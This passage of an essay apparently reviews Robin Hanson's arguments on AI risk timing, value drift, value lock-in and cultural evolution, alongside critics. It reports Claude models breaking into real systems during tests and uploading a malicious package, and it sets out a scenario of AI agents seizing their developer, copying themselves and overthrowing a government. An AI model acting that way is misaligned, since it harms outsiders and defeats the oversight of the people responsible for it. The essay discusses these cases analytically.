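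Hanson told AI Impacts that he was still baffled. If Christiano was worried only about wealth changing hands, Hanson said, any large social change can cause that, and it was no reason to start early. Christiano's later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021) comes closer to giving a reason. He said that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they can't undo it, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose them. So the work has a deadline even without foom, since people have to solve the problem before they delegate. Whether 2019 was too soon to begin still depends on how far off that deadline was.

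Other writers have criticized Hanson's reliance on competition. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is to blame. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the later idea that people lose influence because machines out-compete them in almost every role, including making decisions. Hanson's competing firms and armies restrain one another, but they also have every reason to replace their human staff, and it is hard to see why the restraint would continue once the people it was meant to protect are gone.

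### A reply from Yudkowsky's side

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) defends a view closer to foom than Hanson's. Hanson had restated his position that year, predicting that AI would probably transform the economy sometime in the next few centuries. Judging from past economic transitions, he expected the change to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to catch AIs whose goals had gone wrong.

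The post questions whether such trends apply at all. It argues that someone asked whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would first work out what the bomb does, rather than start from the usual length of economic transitions. Only then could they tell whether the trend was relevant. Hanson had also used a version of his year-1000 analogy set in 1500. The post agrees that planning so far ahead is hard, but replies that people in 1500 were not a decade or two away from building something much smarter than themselves that might kill them all.

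Hanson complained in the comments that his critic made several unlikely assumptions and offered no other basis for estimating rates, only uncertainty. That seems fair for parts of the post. Hanson had argued that a sudden winner would face huge internal coordination problems, and the critic answered by asserting that a superintelligence could handle them. But another commenter raised a practical objection to Hanson's faith in testing, pointing out that AI developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run if such an ability appeared.

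### Building a field before it is needed

The AI Impacts interviewers put a more modest case to Hanson, that even if AI is distant, people can build a research field now so that enough trained researchers exist when the problem arrives. He replied that people should build a field just before they want to use it, so the time it takes to build should roughly match the time until the need. If the two differ by a factor of ten, he said, the effort is wasted.

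Toby Ord had already worked through the trade-off in his 2014 piece *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, where he agrees with much of what Hanson says. People are nearsighted about the future, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

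Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. It helps to correct a mistaken course before people have followed it for years, and to learn skills while there is time to use them. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end won't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure of this. He guessed that early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work later. Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years away.

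Ord saw a long wait for AI as a reason to change the kind of work, whereas Hanson wanted most people to turn to other scenarios. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, conceded part of Hanson's point in his January 2020 talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. His case for the work depended on human-level AI being plausible within 50 years, and he would not have done it if he thought AI was 500 years away and another transformative technology only 20 years away.

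In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an example of how long it takes to build a field. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. If people need that advice in the late 2020s, then by Hanson's own test Dafoe started at about the right time.

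### The forecast of a century

Hanson's estimate of the distance has held up badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal Anthropic data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

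The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had seen signs of the same thing earlier in the year. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, by a factor of 4. Employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but the rise would be misleading only if their bias had also grown. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected that AI would become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially.

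Even forecasters who expect a longer wait expect it to be much shorter than Hanson's century. Ord's example of a forecaster with a long timeline was Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for automating all remote work was 2045. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that it was between 3 and 100 years away. Hanson's 2019 minimum of a century is near the far end of that range.

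Hanson's best remaining support is his point about messy details. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AIs manage a real café and a shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Hanson said he would be impressed by an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated environment. Managing a business is much closer to that test than well-specified tasks are, though it is also much harder than what he asked of the insect.

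Hanson did better on lumpiness, the question of whether one breakthrough could put a single project far ahead. In November 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If a single project had found the secret of intelligence, its rivals would not be that close.

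A three-month lead means more when progress is faster, though, because at double the pace it covers as much progress as six months used to. Raschka's comparison also covers only public models, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away without any single breakthrough. The larger problem for Hanson's advice is that progress came in many steps, as he expected, and still came quickly. Smooth progress was supposed to give people plenty of warning, but it can't do that if the steps are fast enough.

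### Learning control from real failures

In 2022 Hanson wrote that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

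These cases fit Hanson's account of how people learn control in some ways. They were not coups, and the failures were limited and had specific causes that engineers can now test for. Nobody in 2010 could have predicted a misconfigured simulation. But the victims were outsiders, so other firms had reason to care whether Anthropic kept control of its models, which Hanson had expected to be the exception. Learning from visible failures also works only while AIs don't hide them, and these cases don't guarantee that later models won't.

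Christiano has become far more worried about the next step. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a November interview in which Christiano described AI agents taking over the company that built them, copying themselves across the internet and overthrowing the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain, but thought all this might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, a society's first small AI failures could come within a year or two of a large one from which it cannot recover.

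### Crying wolf

Hanson also feared that early alarms would make people ignore later ones. He said enthusiasts had been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years and nobody listened to them any more. In his view, a hundred experts can cautiously warn that a pipe might break and keep their credibility, but a hundred thousand fans shouting that it will break soon will probably discredit everybody who gives the warning.

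So far, years of warnings about AI evidently haven't made the public stop listening. In October 2026, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term, short for "probability of doom", "suddenly mainstream", and quoted an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The same month, *Time* published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, in which Irving (2026) puts that chance at about 50%. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse.

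Hanson's fear could still come true, because people lose trust mainly when a predicted date passes and nothing happens. Ord expects some loss of trust in 2027, since many people heard that the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" was a firm prediction, though the project meant it as an illustration.

In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, Shapira puts Hanson's July 2024 estimate of the danger at under 1% and his own at about 50%. Faster progress doesn't by itself refute Hanson's figure, which also rests on competition and ordinary methods of control. Someone who accepts that figure could apply Hanson's rule and still find that AI risk gets too much attention. But even at 1%, the advice to wait is harder to defend, because savings need decades to grow and the systems people were supposed to wait for are already in use.

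## How far to shape the values of future generations

Hanson agrees with longtermists that a vast future is worth protecting from extinction, collapse or stagnation, but he disagrees with many of them about trying to steer the values of future generations. He thinks nobody has ever had much control over those values, and that a power strong enough to control them would itself be dangerous.

### Out of control in every generation

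Value drift is change over time in what people, cultures or machines care about. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that it is much older than AI, and that every generation has found that it could not control the next one and that the next one's values were changing. He said that unless somebody can put a bound on such change, you have to model it as a random walk, a series of steps in unpredictable directions. The typical distance from the start of a random walk grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. If each generation takes one step, values typically end up about 10 steps away after 100 generations and about 100 steps away after 10,000.

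Some people expect human nature to supply the bound. Hanson called that "not much of an assurance", especially once people can alter minds directly.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argued that large changes in values are also coming soon. Human culture is very plastic, and for 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. So even without AI, our descendants will soon have very different values, and if the change is fast enough, they will live alongside people alive today and be more powerful than them. Hanson thought this was close to what people fear from foom. The main differences he saw were that foom's descendants are made of metal and maths, that the change is supposed to be faster, and that a single AI is less likely to respect the property of obsolete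 humans.

Hanson wrote that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of it if they had seen it coming, as the public in effect did with nuclear energy. He granted in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that such fears can be reasonable, but thought people who have them should try to slow change in general. He pointed out that people have had similar worries about immigration, gay marriage and letting the young question tradition.

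The claim that all this holds without AI is less certain than it looks. Hanson bases the fifty-fold figure on past trends and theory, but in *The Age of Em*, his most detailed description of such an economy, copied minds do the work. If growth that fast requires machine minds of some kind, most of the cultural change he predicts will arrive with them, and anyone who fears that change has good reason to focus on AI.

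### AIs as descendants

Hanson calls AIs our descendants, and he thinks much of the fear of them is "othering", treating a group as dangerous because it is different. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay, he argued that AIs won't be very different from humans. Firms will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs will have to fill jobs that humans have shaped. Like people, they may behave strangely in unusual situations or deceive when they can get away with it.

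Hanson also doubts that kindness is the main reason people don't seize each other's property. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but he thinks they are deterred mainly by the law, social disapproval and the fear that a first seizure would make it easier for somebody to do the same to them. He expects such incentives to restrain AIs too. He would not enslave any AI that might plausibly resent it, partly because a revolt could be terrible and partly because freedom would cost owners little, since AIs are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages near subsistence. Free AIs might still slowly grow richer than humans, who could live comfortably but would no longer run civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable, even if the AIs earn their position under the rules we now apply to each other.

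The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to the charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He wrote that people like Yudkowsky don't care that AI minds run on silicon and are generally happy to care about AI welfare. He added that some differences do justify fear. For example, if Bob likes to murder and is gaining power, it is fine to want to control him. Carlsmith thought Hanson inferred too quickly that AIs trained to fit the human economy would have values like ours, and was too ready to assume that laws would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

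One commenter thought Carlsmith had missed part of the argument. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, the commenter said, but they don't see themselves as a side, and AIs may not either. Another replied that if AIs aren't aligned with human interests, the result may look much the same to us whether or not they unite.

### Whether AI values could stray further

Hanson returned to the comparison in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that you can predict little about what a mind will want later from its training, just as you could not have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that this argument is too broad, because it applies to any descendants changed by training or selection,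 including human ones.

Some people had told Hanson that AI is different because its values may change faster. He answered that human culture will also change quickly, and that he wasn't sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the beings involved experience. Others said that human desires are less pliable than those of AI. He saw much less difference than they did, since culture makes people quite pliable.

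Clock time matters to people alive now. People living today will have to deal with the result if values become unrecognisable in ten years, but not if the change takes a thousand. In 2023, Hanson described the conflict that arises in the faster case.

Hanson's argument about pliability is also weak. He has accepted that an AI not copied from a brain could in principle have any values at all, and he relies on the human roles that early AIs will fill to limit those values. But a role mostly constrains the behaviour an employer can observe. Human biology constrains values more, since every generation is born wanting food, comfort and company. If values drift like a random walk, a steady pull back towards the start limits how far they go, however many steps they take. AIs have no such pull unless their builders supply one, and their steps may be longer. A single step ten times the usual length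 goes as far as 100 ordinary steps typically do.

The best reply on Hanson's side is that developers do steer AIs toward friendliness. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the essay on the EA Forum in January 2026, quoted an argument by the philosopher Maarten Boudry that AIs are domesticated. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and companies likewise decide which AIs to develop and release. Parents have never had that much control over their children. But this selection favors friendly AIs only as long as humans do the choosing and can tell which systems are really friendly.

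The replies under Grilo's post also show how hard it is to settle what people can predict from training. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because animals evolve crude detectors for useful things like calories, and a new stimulus can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way.

### What follows if human values drift too

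Carlsmith was more interested in the other half of Hanson's comparison, the claim that future humans will also be very different. Suppose human values drift until our descendants are like "paperclippers", imaginary AIs that want only to make paperclips, and their world is worthless to us. Carlsmith argued that anyone who wants the future to have value should then want more control over humans as well as AIs.

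Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everybody is glad of the process that produced them. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad after thinking it over. The traditional answer is yes, because Aristotle would reject slavery if someone explained why it was wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning has done much to change values. In that case the Greeks might be horrified by us even on reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith doesn't see why that would be good.

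He suspected that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also shared some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people and thought AI safety researchers should feel it too.

Carlsmith seems right that the comparison can't settle the matter alone, since it could make someone either calmer about AI or more worried about their grandchildren. To reach his conclusion, Hanson also has to show that trying to control values does more harm than letting them drift. His arguments for that are mostly in his writing on value lock-in.

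### Two routes to lock-in

MacAskill's main worry in *What We Owe The Future* was value lock-in, a point after which the values that govern the world stop changing for a very long time. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complained that the book mixed up two ways this could happen. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the second, nobody takes over, and competition in a stable environment gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

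MacAskill's argument that a takeover could happen started from the fact that software can be copied exactly and need not die, so an advanced AI or an em could hold the same values forever. Hanson replied that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but its values change too, and it "rots". MacAskill's argument therefore required a power that had both kept its values stable and beaten everyone else, and Hanson thought foom was the only scenario in the book that came close. He added that even then the winner would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

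The most direct answer comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In their scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at most tasks, to enforce it. The rulers give the AGI control of the police and military robots and store copies of it in many places. As the working AIs learn and change, the rulers can reload the original to check whether the others still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant in the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

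Firms and nations drift partly because nobody can consult their founders, so this is a good reply to Hanson's examples. But it assumes that people can reliably give an AI a goal, and that whoever holds power will keep obeying the old copy.

MacAskill's case also no longer depends on foom. It is speculative at every step, but Hanson can no longer say that it offers only one route to a takeover. If AI makes growth accelerate, MacAskill argues, a small lead could become decisive, and countries that stayed roughly equal could still bind each other with treaties enforced by AIs that both sides can inspect. He thinks the forces that used to upset every regime, such as the deaths of rulers and the rebellion of children, may run out. With such technology, Stalin could have uploaded his mind and staffed the Politburo with copies, and people may be able to design the next generation's preferences.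 MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

### The long reflection

Some longtermists want humanity to put off irreversible choices until it has worked out what is valuable, a period they call the long reflection. Toby Ord suggested "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill once mentioned perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argued that a long reflection would require something like a world government.

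*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post on the EA Forum, excerpts his argument that people's many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He argues that a long reflection would have to prevent all such change for centuries, which would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

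MacAskill's book also proposes international limits on how populous any one country can become, by analogy with antitrust law, so that no single culture crowds out the rest. Hanson thought that any body able to enforce such limits could lock in its own values, and that MacAskill had overlooked this danger. MacAskill did write of a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent something worse. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later work by MacAskill, strengthens Hanson's point. It describes "lock-in escape velocity", where a government sure of power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. The same mechanism could apply equally to a government meant to protect a period of reflection.

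Defenders on the EA Forum replied that a reflection could forbid only changes that are impossible to undo and allow many that are very hard to undo. Hanson answered that if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to undo, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. One defender thought even an endless reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity or severe value drift among ems. Hanson preferred an unregulated world of ems to an endless reflection, and said it would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. Another commenter objected that advanced AI will probably arrive long before anybody has finished reflecting for several centuries. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique on the same forum, also warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to reason about morality.

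Hanson's preference for leaving competition alone carries a risk too. He accepts that competition may also make values converge, and he only guesses that this would take much longer than convergence under a regulator. If he is wrong, the values that spread best or best help their holders fight would dominate the future.

### Cultural drift and falling fertility

Hanson has since come to fear value drift himself. At the forecasting conference Manifest in 2024, he said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem".

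Hanson thinks cultures evolve somewhat as species do. Selection among many separate cultures removes harmful norms, because the groups that hold them shrink or disappear. He argues that this process has become much weaker in the last few centuries. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture, leaving little variety to select from. Cultures also hardly ever die now, because of peace and wealth. Conditions change faster, and people admire activists who push for new norms that have little to do with survival.

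In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson calls falling fertility the clearest symptom, since healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty. He considers two explanations. Old habits may no longer work as they once did, because contraception, for instance, lets people follow them without having children. Weaker selection may also be correcting such failures too slowly and letting norms drift.

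Hanson expects several centuries of shrinking population and very little innovation. The Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years. At that rate they would grow about a thousandfold in two centuries, so they could eventually dominate a less liberal world. Hanson called this "pretty bad" but "not existential", though centuries without innovation would be much like the stagnation that he and MacAskill both want to avoid. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, a podcast interview, he said he had struggled for three years to get people to engage with the subject.

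A Less Wrong writer replied in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* by asking from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that stopped having children, the writer argued, cultural selection is working as it should. Hanson seems to mind losing liberalism and innovation, which people in his own culture value. The writer thought Hanson could say so without the evolutionary theory.

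This objection is also in tension with Hanson's earlier views. In *The End of Culture*, he wants people to learn to track and steer cultural change, perhaps starting with companies. He thinks doing this on a large scale will probably require more competent governments. A government that can steer a whole culture sounds a lot like the central power he warned MacAskill about. Hanson would have it aim for cultures that survive and spread, whereas MacAskill hopes for moral progress through argument. But choosing survival as the goal is also a choice about what future people should value.

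Hanson's more hopeful solution depends on AI. He writes in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that people resist letting capitalism control much more of human life but may let it control the world of AIs, where competition could restore strong selection. He fears that people will prevent this, either by loving AIs enough to shield them from the market or by passing laws that tie AIs to human culture. On this view, the alignment work that many effective altruists fund could do harm. A commenter objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out.

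### Who should inherit the future

Some people now openly ask what kind of AI should replace humanity. Daniel Faggella interviews guests on that question in a podcast series called "Worthy Successor", and Hanson's episode is titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. MacAskill is warier, but he concedes that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Calling its takeover bad for the long term therefore requires judging that civilisation worse than a human one, as he suspects most of his readers do.

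In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill suggested that effective altruists take up AI welfare, the economic and political rights of AIs, and the danger that humans use AI to stage coups. The EA Forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift of attention from AI takeover to small groups of humans seizing power. It also gives the older argument for worrying more about AI, which is that an AI's goals may be alien, while people pursuing human goals usually still have a use for other humans.

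A participant in the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* started from nearly the same premise as Hanson, that future humans will be very different from us if people can redesign themselves and their children and evolutionary pressures select their beliefs. The participant inferred that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Hanson doesn't draw that conclusion, because he expects joy and happiness to be common even among minds quite unlike ours.
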